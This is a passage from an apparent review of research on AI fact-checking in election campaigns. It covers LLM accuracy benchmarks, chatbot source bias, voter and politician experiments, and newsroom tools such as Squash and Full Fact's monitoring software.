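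Chen and colleagues then gave LLMs written procedures based on the guidelines of the French news agency Agence France-Presse. The procedures covered tasks such as judging a source and comparing independent reports. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.8%, and the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 76.9%. Most of the gain came from using the procedures during the search for evidence. Macro F1, which gives each type of verdict equal weight, stayed at or below 0.50 for every model, so the models were still poor at the rarer verdicts.

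The AVeriTeC claims that Lu and Setiawan (2026) used in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* date from 2020 or earlier, which gives models another advantage over a fact-checker on debate night. Lu and Setiawan worked out when each page of AVeriTeC's evidence first appeared. On a true-or-false version of the test, accuracy was 84.4% with all the pages and 78.2% with only those they could date to before the claim. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to having less evidence. On a second set of claims, about numbers, the difference was negligible because few pages were newer than the claims.

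Lu and Setiawan also looked for signs that a model remembered how stories had turned out. They gave Qwen3-14B claims without evidence, then replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. The share of true claims it correctly identified fell from 42% to 13%. The model may have been relying on memory, but removing names also makes some claims impossible to judge, such as a claim that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease. Part of the drop would therefore occur even in a model that remembered no outcomes.

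Regularly adding new claims can reduce the problem. *VeriTaS* (2026) describes a collection of 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations that its developers plan to update every quarter. However, a recent claim may not require new information, as the Barron Trump example shows.

### Before and after a fact-check appears

Search tools can be very good at finding facts that journalists have just reported. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, written from same-day BBC articles over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. Accuracy fell when the chatbots were not given answer options, and fell to between 19% and 70% when the questions contained a false detail.

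The false details are more relevant to fact-checking, because anyone who asks about a politician's false claim is likely to repeat part of it. But each question had an answer in a BBC article. On debate night there may be no article that compares the candidate's number with the official figures, so the model would have to make the comparison itself.

From February 2026, Full Fact reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions shortly before publishing a check, then repeated the questions afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most involved images and videos, but the errors also included a false claim by Grok that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. Some answers improved once a chatbot could cite the published check, but others stayed wrong.

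Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website got the same claims right when the company tried them later. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. These objections are fair against a ranking of chatbots but weaker against the finding that some answers changed after publication, since Full Fact used the same connection both times. Google also ran its test after the checks were online, so the test doesn't show what its website would have answered before then.

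### The sources that models cite

DeVerna and colleagues also rated the reliability of the sites cited by OpenAI's two search models, using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. Nearly 99% of the cited sources were in the "generally credible" range, according to Stanford's summary of the research, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

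The sources also leaned left, on a scale from −1 (sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter) to +1 (sites that only Republicans shared). The most common combination was a leaning of −0.3 and a perfect reliability score, the same as PolitiFact's own scores.

PolitiFact was the most cited source, as expected in a test that used only claims it had checked. But the cited sources still leaned left when DeVerna and colleagues excluded it. They suggest that the models or their search tools may be biased, or that reliable sites may tend to have more left-leaning audiences. The study cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by giving a model equally reliable pages that all contain the answer but have audiences with different political leanings, and recording which ones it cites.

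The measure also describes who shared a site, not what its articles contain, so a page of official statistics can score left of centre because Democrats link to it more often. A left-leaning list of sources does not show that the verdicts favoured Democrats. To test that, researchers would have to compare how often the models rated false claims true and true claims false for Democrats and for Republicans.

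In May 2026 Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, reported testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), all four routinely relied on foreign state-owned media. Biased answers from Grok mostly favoured the right, and those from the other three favoured the left. The questions covered foreign affairs as well as American politics, which may explain why state-owned outlets appeared more often than in the PolitiFact test.

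### Party positions in the German and Dutch elections

Many campaign claims are about what a rival party wants to do. To check one, a model must first report that party's position correctly. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using material from the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. They did not test whether the parties' factual claims were true.

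The researchers took party positions from Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, official voting guides in which parties explain where they stand on a list of statements. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about seven German and eight Dutch parties, and supplied a short text with each question. Some texts stated the party's position clearly. In others, the researchers removed the position, made it vague, added a passage that contradicted it, surrounded it with irrelevant passages, or replaced it with an opposing party's position. Three other LLMs then answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it added unsupported claims or noted that the text was unclear.

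The models met 97% of the criteria on average when the German texts were clear. Irrelevant passages and swapped positions made almost no difference. The average fell to 86% when the position was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when the passages contradicted each other.

When a text did not state the party's position, GPT-5.4 always declined to give one. Claude and Qwen usually noted that it was missing but often answered from memory, and 93% of Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position, as did 79% of Qwen's. The models tended to read a definite position into vague texts. When German texts were contradictory, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in whichever passage came first, but this pattern did not appear in the Dutch test.

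All three models also toned down strong political language, especially that of the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. GPT-5.4 did this less when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", which suggests that the names were part of the cause. Otherwise, differences between parties were small when the texts were clear. The largest difference appeared when the party's position was missing from the text. Qwen then scored 28 points lower for Die Linke than for the other German parties because it answered from memory more often.

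Answering from memory is risky during a campaign because a party may have changed its position since the model was trained, even if 93% accuracy might satisfy a voter. The good results with swapped positions are less reassuring than they look, because a model passed by reporting the position in the text, which the party did not hold. A fact-checking tool should detect the conflict and search for another source.

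Peters and colleagues did not have people check the LLM judges' decisions. Those decisions agreed least on whether a reply had softened the party's language, so for that question the differences between parties are more informative than the exact scores.

### When professionals disagree

Most of these tests use one organisation's verdict as the right answer. This is reasonable when the only choice is between true and false, because the earlier comparisons showed that fact-checkers who cover the same claim rarely contradict each other. A single verdict is less reliable for finer ratings, because fact-checkers agree much less about how misleading a claim is.

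Suppose a fact-checker from another newsroom always agrees with PolitiFact about which half of the scale a claim belongs in, but chooses a neighbouring rating for three claims in ten. Her macro F1 would be about 0.7 on six ratings and 1.0 on two. DeVerna and colleagues give no human score for comparison, so it is unclear how far the models fell below a competent professional. GPT-4o scored 0.76 with web search, which might beat a professional's score, but only because it could often find PolitiFact's answer.

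Some of the problem remains even with fewer verdicts. Renault and colleagues, cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), found that Grok agreed with hired fact-checkers on 57.9% of 188 posts when the choices were true, false and uncertain. AVeriTeC has a separate verdict for claims with conflicting evidence or selectively chosen facts. This lets a model report a dispute, but it also adds a distinction that the people labelling the claims may disagree on.

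Another approach is to settle raters' disagreements before scoring. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI had at least two specialists rate each claim in its test data, with a senior expert deciding when they differed. The raters marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and gave ambiguous or legitimately disputed claims the benefit of the doubt. An AI judge, adjusted to match their ratings, did the large-scale scoring.

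The Star reported that, even under that lenient rule, nearly 36% of the four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The share of individual claims that were wrong could be much lower, because one answer can contain many claims. If each answer contains ten claims and each claim has a 4% chance of being false, about a third of answers will contain an error.

Researchers can also test a model without deciding which verdict is right. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) gave six LLMs the same statements, changing only the wording that indicated the speaker's gender. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the wording. Some changes may be random, but five of the models showed a statistically significant tilt in one direction.

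Researchers could apply the same method to political parties by attributing one statement about unemployment to a Democrat and then to a Republican, and counting how often the verdict changed. They would also need to repeat each version several times to measure random changes, and to leave out claims whose truth depends on the speaker, such as "I voted against the war."

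## Experiments on voters and on politicians

A correct verdict helps voters only if they believe it. To affect an election, it must also change how they vote or what politicians say. Researchers test these effects by showing fact-checks to randomly selected people and comparing those people with others who saw none. Most of these experiments have used checks written by people. Researchers usually find that a check makes beliefs more accurate, even among supporters of the politician it corrects, but hardly changes which candidate people prefer.

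### What human fact-checks do

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments run during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The first dealt with Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he suggested that crime was rising sharply. The researchers surveyed 1,203 people through a polling company and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A control group read an article about birdwatching, and everyone else read a news article about Trump's claims. Some versions of the news article contained only the claims. Others added FBI statistics showing a long fall in violent crime, and some of these also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the statistics.

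Participants then rated how crime had changed on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant a larger increase. In the polling company's sample, Trump supporters averaged 4.17 after reading the claims alone and 3.31 after reading them with the statistics, about the same as Clinton supporters who read the claims alone (3.30). When the article also included the chairman's denial, Trump supporters averaged 3.62, still well below 4.17. They also rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check.

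Their opinion of Trump did not change measurably, though the experiment could have missed a small effect. Among Trump supporters on Mechanical Turk, his rating fell by 0.21 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.25.

In the second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked people to watch the first presidential debate and surveyed them as soon as it ended. Half read a correction of Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. The correction made beliefs about unemployment in those states more accurate among both candidates' supporters. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read it were less likely to say he had won the debate, but their voting intentions did not differ from those of supporters who had not read it. The comparison of voting intentions included only 527 people, too few to detect a shift of two or three percentage points, which would be enough to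 decide a close election.

A French experiment tested whether a fact-check can undo the benefit a politician gets from a misleading claim. In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,480 people during the 2017 presidential campaign, in five regions where the far right was strong. One group read misleading statements by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, about immigration. A second group read official figures on the same subjects, a third read Le Pen's statements followed by the figures, and a control group read nothing.

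Le Pen's statements raised the share of people who intended to vote for her by five percentage points. Adding the official figures corrected people's beliefs, but her support rose just as much. Distrust of the figures cannot explain this, because most people who read them remembered them and gave the right answers. Barrera and colleagues suggest instead that any mention of immigration, accurate or not, made voters give more weight to Le Pen's main issue. In line with this, people who read only the official figures became better informed but no less likely to support her.

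The official figures also only partly offset the effect of Le Pen's statements. Her statements alone raised the share of people who thought refugees came for economic reasons by 13 percentage points, compared with seven points when the official figures followed. A tool that checks only the numbers in a speech could also leave part of the speech's effect in place.

Among these French voters, the gain from a false claim (*b* in the earlier discussion of deterrence) was five points, and exposing the claim as false did not reduce it. But people stated their voting intentions right after reading, and Barrera and colleagues expect such effects to fade. The comparison between the groups is therefore more reliable than the five-point figure.

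The largest later test found the same pattern for beliefs and attitudes. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people, run in the last two months of the 2020 American campaign. The experiments used 21 false claims and PolitiFact's checks of them. On a 100-point scale, seeing a false claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points, and seeing the check as well lowered belief by 10.5 points. About 66% of that effect remained when the researchers surveyed people again at least a week later. In the two experiments with a third survey, half remained after more than two weeks.

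Feelings towards the politicians and groups changed by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. The sample is much larger than in the 2016 experiments, so this is stronger evidence that the effect is negligible. The checks made the beliefs of both parties' supporters more accurate, but Democrats changed their beliefs more than Republicans did when a check contradicted a claim that suited their own side. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied the periods around the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that fact-checks changed even Trump supporters' views about claims of election fraud.

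Fact-checks that confirm a candidate's statements are one exception. Coppock and colleagues cite an experiment by Wintersieck in which people rated a candidate's debate performance more highly after a fact-check showed that the candidate's statements were accurate. The participants were students at one university and the election was for a state office, so the result may not apply to a presidential race, where most voters already have firm opinions.

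### Experiments with machine verdicts

Before testing LLMs against PolitiFact's ratings, the same research group studied how people react to an LLM's fact-checks. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw human fact-checks, a third saw an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, and a fourth could click to reveal that answer. About half of the participants said which headlines they believed, and the rest said which they would share.

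The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines (60%) and six of the 20 false ones (30%) has a discernment of 30 points. Human fact-checks raised average discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's answers lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone saw them, a change small enough to be due to chance, and made almost no difference when people could choose whether to look. Human fact-checks also raised discernment in sharing by nine points, while ChatGPT's answers produced no gain.

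ChatGPT had correctly rated 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as uncertain. But it rated only three of the 20 true headlines as true, with four rated as false and 13 as uncertain. This was a serious weakness, because the human checks had helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines about 16 points. ChatGPT's checks also made people 13 points less likely to believe true headlines it had rated as false, and nine points more likely to believe false headlines it had rated as uncertain.

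People who chose to read ChatGPT's answers were more likely to believe false headlines, including headlines it had correctly labeled false. The answers may not have caused this, because people who choose to read them may differ from those who don't. The experiment also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date. It is still a reason not to judge a tool only by how many falsehoods it catches.

Newer chatbots have done better. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that LLM fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional checks had in other studies. Those studies used different claims and participants, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. The experiment covered Grok and Perplexity, which both answer questions on X. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a check when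 they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A chatbot associated with one political side may therefore have less influence on the other, even when its verdict is correct.

Crediting a check to AI can also make it more persuasive. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans fictional social media posts endorsing real statements by Trump, most of them false. Labels credited to AI reduced reactions, reposts and comments on the false posts, while labels credited to independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. Across all types of label, however, engagement with misleading posts fell by only 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%.

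### Left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether a chatbot's politics affect how much people learn from it. They built two chatbots from GPT-5.1 with web search. One used left-leaning news sites, such as MSNBC and Mother Jones, and was instructed to reflect left-leaning views. The other used right-leaning sites, such as Fox News and Breitbart, and was instructed to reflect right-leaning views. Both had to start with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and to cite a fact-checking organisation where possible.

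Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, for four headlines each. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two after seeing examples of the news sites each one used. 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

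The table shows how average trust in a headline changed after the conversation.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Both chatbots (412 people) | Chosen chatbot (293 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

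Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, but a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. An inconclusive verdict usually lowered trust, even in true headlines, although the two studies' results differ for those. Some participants apparently took "unverifiable" as a reason for doubt when it only meant that the chatbot had not found enough evidence.

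The chatbots' politics mattered little. Both chatbots lowered trust in false headlines among liberals and conservatives. In the first study only, however, when a chatbot confirmed a true headline that favoured the other side, participants' trust in the headline rose less if the chatbot seemed politically distant from them than if it seemed more moderate.

Choosing a like-minded chatbot did little harm in this experiment because both chatbots were usually right. The left-leaning one correctly judged 88% to 91% of headlines, depending on the study and whether the headlines were true or false. The right-leaning one correctly judged 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones. If one side's preferred chatbot were much less accurate, its users could end up worse informed, since people also followed wrong verdicts.

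The figures for wrong and inconclusive verdicts are less certain than those for correct ones. The researchers did not assign these verdicts at random. The chatbots gave them on headlines that were difficult for them to check, and people may react differently to such headlines whatever the verdict. The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in trust could come from answering the same question again.

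### Why the results differ

Accuracy probably explains much of the gap between the 2024 and 2026 results. A rough calculation applies the changes in the table to the verdicts that ChatGPT 3.5 gave in 2024. With the first study's figures, average trust would fall by 0.46 for true headlines and by 0.75 for false ones, so the difference in trust between the two would grow by only 0.29. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and gave the opposite verdict otherwise, the difference would grow by 1.40. With the second study's figures, it would grow by 0.91 for ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts and by 1.62 for the 90% accurate chatbot's.

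The two estimates for ChatGPT 3.5 are far apart because it gave inconclusive verdicts on 13 of the 20 true headlines, and the two studies differ on how people respond to such verdicts. Both estimates are still gains, whereas DeVerna and colleagues found none, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The tasks also differed. In 2024, participants read fixed answers from a model that could not search the web. In 2026, participants in the experiment with the two political chatbots chatted with the bots live, could ask follow-up questions, and saw links to sources. He, Horne and Nevo also point out that their headlines were all recent, while those in the older experiment covered a wider range of dates. The measures differed too, and someone who becomes a little more confident can move up a five-point scale without changing a yes-or-no answer. To separate these causes, researchers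 could show everyone the same headlines and verdicts and vary only whether people read a fixed answer or have a conversation.

The newer chatbots also had help from published fact-checks, which a tool would often lack on debate night. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots had instructions to cite those sites.

### Unlabelled claims and wrongly labelled ones

A fact-check can affect belief in claims it does not mention. If some false headlines carry a warning, people may take the lack of a warning on other headlines as a sign that those are true. In a 2020 study cited by He, Horne and Nevo, Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect.

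Readers can reasonably infer that an unflagged claim is more likely to be true if they know how much a tool checks. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and the tool flags 15 of those 20 and no true claims. Of the 85 unflagged claims, 80 are true, so an unflagged claim has a 94% chance of being true, compared with 80% for a claim picked at random. But if the tool never checks claims about water quality, an unflagged water claim still has only an 80% chance of being true, and a reader who does not know about the gap will put the chance at 94%.

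This means that the choice of which claims to check affects even voters who never look at a politician's overall record. In the earlier example, two parties each made 200 false claims, and fact-checkers covered 60 of Party A's and 30 of Party B's. If every false claim they covered received a warning label, 140 of Party A's false claims and 170 of Party B's would remain unlabelled. Party A would get twice as many labels, and Party B would have more false claims that could seem more credible because they had no label. Both problems would arise even if every verdict were correct.

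Neither DeVerna and colleagues nor He, Horne and Nevo could measure the implied truth effect of machine verdicts, because the tool had covered every headline when they compared people's reactions with and without a check. In a better test, a tool would label only some of the false claims, and researchers would measure belief in the rest. They could also test remedies, such as marking claims the tool has not examined or telling readers which topics it covers. Labelling true claims as true might also help, since most of the benefit of human checks in the 2024 experiment came from greater belief in true headlines.

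Labelling a true claim as false makes people trust it less, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. Both experiments found this effect with machine verdicts. In the earlier factory-jobs example, people who saw the wrong verdict would probably trust the challenger's correct claim less, perhaps by about one point on a five-point scale if they responded like the participants in 2026. Neither experiment tested whether withdrawing a wrong verdict restores trust in the claim, which a newsroom would need to know before relying on corrections.

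Even an accurate tool can discredit many true claims if most of what politicians say is true. Suppose a tool judges 800 true claims and 200 false ones, and is wrong about 5% of each. It will label 40 true claims as false and 10 false claims as true. A newsroom could reduce the more common error by requiring stronger evidence before publishing a "false" verdict, but the tool would then leave more false claims unlabelled, and voters might find some of those more believable because other claims carry labels (the implied truth effect).

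### From a survey to an election

Most of these experiments showed fact-checks to people who might never have looked for one. PolitiFact's traffic figures, which Coppock and colleagues used to select popular checks, roughly indicate how many people find them on their own. Checks of false claims that suited Republicans averaged about 139,000 page views in eight weeks, and checks of false claims that suited Democrats averaged about 45,000. More than 150 million Americans voted in that election. Even if each page view came from a different voter, the average check in the more popular group would have reached less than 0.1% of them, not counting people who saw the result on social media or in the news.

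Headlines are also easier to check than speeches. A headline usually makes one claim in a complete sentence, while a debate answer may combine an accurate number, a misleading comparison and a promise. The French experiment came closer to real political speech because Le Pen's figures were part of an argument. The correction worked better on the figures than on the argument. The 2016 debate experiment was realistic in another way, because people answered right after watching the candidates. No comparable experiment appears to have tested an automated tool during a live debate.

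Follow-up in these experiments is short or absent. The experiments with headlines measured belief or trust immediately, so they cannot show whether the effect of a machine verdict lasts until election day. A related experiment with AI-written material, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), continued past an election. It tested prebunking, which means warning people about false claims before they encounter them. In the last 12 days of the 2024 American campaign, 5,432 registered voters either read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot. Some received material rebutting rumours about election fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and the others received material on unrelated election topics.

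The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours, and belief was still lower when the researchers surveyed 4,385 participants again the week after the election. The rebuttals also increased trust in the election at first, but this gain was not evident in the later survey. Linegar and colleagues think the election result may have hidden it, because people tend to trust an election more when their side has won. Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as conversations did, but only about a tenth of participants received an article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. The results suggest that the effects of AI-written corrections can last at least a week or two, but the experiment did not test verdicts on candidates' statements.

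None of these experiments measured actual votes. Barrera and colleagues tried to check whether participants were sincere about their voting intentions by letting them share real money with a Le Pen supporter. Those who gave more were more likely to say they would vote for Le Pen. This makes the stated intentions more credible, but some people change their minds or stay at home. Researchers could test the effect on votes directly by publishing a tool's verdicts in randomly selected districts and comparing the election results with those elsewhere. They would need a great many districts, because any effect is likely to be tiny.

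### Whether fact-checking deters politicians

Fact-checking could improve an election without changing votes if it made politicians more careful. Nyhan and Reifler ran the best-known test of this, reported in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014). Before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators into three groups. The legislators came from nine American states that had a local branch of PolitiFact. One group received three letters that gave examples of PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire" ratings and warned that a bad fact-check could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. Another group received letters saying only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing.

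During the campaign, PolitiFact or the news media questioned the accuracy of five of the legislators who had received the warnings (1.3%) and 22 of those in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The warned legislators received about as much press coverage as the others, so they probably did not avoid criticism by saying less in public, though they may have made fewer specific claims.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. If the warnings had made no difference, about 11 of the warned legislators would have faced such criticism, so the result depends on about six people. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only results in the direction the researchers predicted. For PolitiFact's ratings alone, the numbers were four and 14, and the difference was not significant. The experiment also measured public criticism, not how many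 false statements the legislators made. According to a later Italian study, the letters announced that fact-checkers were watching and also reminded legislators how lying could hurt them.

In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) tested the effect of real fact-checks. They worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, and followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. Each week for ten weeks, they randomly picked one member who had made a false statement the week before, then picked one of that member's false statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement and tagged the politician on Twitter. In total, it fact-checked ten of the 55 members.

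The researchers compared changes in the statements of politicians whom Pagella Politica had checked with changes in the statements of those it did not check or checked only later. Politicians made fewer false statements for up to eight weeks after a check. The average decrease was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of false statements normally varied. Politicians also made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of them were too vague to check. The number of correct statements did not increase.

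Some of the decrease would probably have happened anyway. Mattozzi and colleagues picked politicians who had just made a false statement, and someone who has had an unusually bad week is likely to do better the next. To measure this, they looked at politicians they could have picked in the same weeks but did not. These politicians also improved, but by less than half as much. This is evidence that fact-checking had a real effect, although ten checked politicians is a very small sample. The results were similar when they added a pilot study and a set of ordinary fact-checks, which brought the total to 20 checked politicians out of 86.

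Fact-checks change few votes, so it is not obvious why politicians would care about them. The result does not seem to arise because unchecked politicians were unaware of the fact-checks, since the researchers also advertised them around parliament. Honest mistakes are not a convincing explanation either, because politicians whom Pagella Politica had already criticised in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the others. Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that repeated criticism may become increasingly damaging, perhaps because politicians worry about promotion or later jobs as well as voters. The loss from exposure, *c*, could then be large enough to deter them even if no voter changes sides.

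These two experiments provide most of the direct evidence. In a 2023 discussion of the Italian study, also titled *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Guriev listed the American experiment as the only related paper, and there appears to be no exact replication. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, the 2026 paper that tested GPT-5.4 against PolitiFact's ratings, reports a null result for social media users in general. This does not contradict the Italian result, because ordinary users may have less to lose from a correction than politicians do.

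Nobody appears to have tested whether an automated tool deters politicians. The Italian study came closest, because a trained classifier first picked out the checkable statements. But Pagella Politica's staff decided which were false and published the checks under the organisation's name, so the politicians were responding to known fact-checkers. Politicians might care less about a verdict from software. Nyhan and Reifler also acknowledge that politicians could become less sensitive to fact-checks as they became more common.

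A test of automated monitoring would have to sample politicians' vague statements as well as their factual claims. A claim detector ignores statements that cannot be checked, so if politicians responded to it by speaking more vaguely, as they did in response to fact-checking in Italy, its records would show fewer false claims even though the information voters received was no more accurate.

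## Newsroom tools in election campaigns

Newsrooms have used automated tools in election campaigns since 2013, mostly to transcribe speeches, pick out claims and find earlier fact-checks. Most of what is known about these tools comes from the people who built them.

### Truth Teller in Virginia

The idea for Truth Teller came from a rally that the Republican politician Michele Bachmann held in Iowa in August 2011. According to Knight Foundation's *Debuting Truth Teller*, an editor at The Washington Post noticed that nobody in the crowd seemed to realise she was misleading them. The Post wanted a program that would transcribe a speech, compare it with a database of fact-checks and report the result while the politician was still talking.

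The Post asked the Knight Foundation for $700,000 and received $50,000, according to Poynter (2016). Its staff built a prototype in three months and tried a public version on debates in Virginia's 2013 election for governor. Checking the claims in a video could take 20 minutes or more. Staff had to keep teaching the program new ways of phrasing the same false claim, and the transcripts contained enough errors that reporters and editors had to step in. When a candidate made a claim that was not in the database, journalists researched and added it.

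Poynter found no political Truth Teller videos after 2014. The Post never announced that the project had ended and declined to share what it had learned. Will Moy, then Full Fact's director, told Poynter that building a demonstration is much easier than building software for routine use.

### How Squash matched the moon landing to a road permit

A team at Duke University built a program called Squash to show fact-checks on screen during live speeches. Its first live test was President Trump's State of the Union address in February 2019. Bill Adair, the PolitiFact founder who later moved to Duke, reported in *During State of the Union, a failure…and a glimpse of Squash* (2019) that Squash produced 20 pop-ups, six of them "in the ballpark".

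One of the other 14 fact-checks was about how long it takes to get a permit to build a road. Squash showed it when Trump celebrated "50 years since brave young pilots flew a quarter of a million miles" to plant a flag on the moon, according to EdScoop's *Duke U. pits fact-checking apps against Trump's State of the Union speech* (2019).

*The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021) describes how Squash produces a pop-up. Squash sends short audio clips to Google's speech-recognition service, which returns text. ClaimBuster then picks out the sentences that look worth checking. It tends to give a high score to a sentence with, for example, two numbers and a past-tense verb, even when nobody disputes it.

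Next, a search program compares the sentence with a database of published fact-checks. The database probably held nothing about the moon landing, so the program should have returned no match. Instead, it matched the sentence with the Washington Post's road-permit check because both contained the word "years". No person reviewed the matches at that stage, so a summary of the road-permit check appeared on the screen. The public did not see it because the team was testing Squash internally.

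Other mistakes came from the transcript. When a former governor of Iowa spoke in 2020 of a powerful storm that had hit the state, the speech-recognition service produced "Armpit sweat". A search program that receives that text is unlikely to find a check about storm damage. Jun Yang, a computer scientist on the Duke team, told EdScoop that the accuracy of one component may affect the others.

Christopher Guess, the project's lead technologist, tried adding subject tags, so that a sentence about guns would be compared only with fact-checks about guns. Tags would probably have ruled out the road permit. Guess found the method promising but did not get to test it on a large scale.

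### Adding a human editor

The team then built Gardener, a screen that shows an editor the matches Squash suggests. From then on, an editor made the final decision, either picking the best match or rejecting them all. Poynter reported that Duke tested Squash and Gardener together at the 2020 party conventions.

An editor can remove bad matches but cannot add missing ones. In the 2019 speech, a perfect editor would have deleted 14 pop-ups and kept six, raising precision from 30% to 100% without covering any more claims. Squash often showed nothing while politicians made one factual claim after another. During a news conference by President Biden, it found two matches in more than an hour. Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), which Adair wrote with Mark Stencel, reports that a speech by Trump might produce several dozen matches, while one by Andrew Yang, a candidate in the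 2020 Democratic primaries, might produce none.

The Duke team estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, across many topics. It worked best in presidential debates and at conventions, and the team could not use it for state and local events because too few checks existed. Claim matching is therefore most useful where fact-checkers have already published many checks. PolitiFact had published about 1,300 checks of Trump by 2026, according to iMEdD Lab, while most members of Congress went four years without one.

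Squash's pop-ups could confuse viewers even when the transcript, match and verdict were all correct. Each pop-up showed an earlier check of a similar claim, so the team labelled it "Related fact-check". It stayed on screen for 15 seconds, long enough for the candidates to make two more claims. If Biden and Trump had just contradicted each other about immigration, a viewer could not tell which of them the word "False" was about and might apply it to the wrong one.

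Duke stopped work on Squash in 2021 after four years. In 2024, Adair told the Associated Press that automated attempts to put fact-checks on television screens had largely failed, and that networks had shown little interest in on-screen checking for that year's election (Bauder, *Fact checks were prevalent during and after the Biden-Trump debate*).

### Full Fact in the 2024 British election

Full Fact gave its software a smaller role. During the six-week 2024 campaign, its tools monitored 136 million words in 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts, according to Full Fact's *General election 2024, fact checked* (2024). Staff and 18 volunteers also spent more than 450 hours looking for claims themselves. They published 217 verdicts, or about one for every 630,000 words monitored. Most of the selection therefore happened after the monitoring, and Full Fact has not reported how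 many of the 217 claims its tools found first.

The charity Full Fact covered nine debates and other broadcasts live. Its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes how four to ten fact-checkers worked in one shared document. Software supplied a transcript and flagged possible repeats of claims Full Fact had already checked. One person entered each new claim in a table, several others researched the claims, and at least two editors decided what to publish. During the first debate between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, the team published more than 20 posts.

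Much of that speed came from preparation. Before and during the campaign, more than a dozen people compiled a document of claims that politicians were likely to repeat, with verdicts and sources. By election day it was 22,785 words long. A tool that searches such a document has a much better chance of finding a match than Squash had, because the people who wrote it were trying to predict the speeches.

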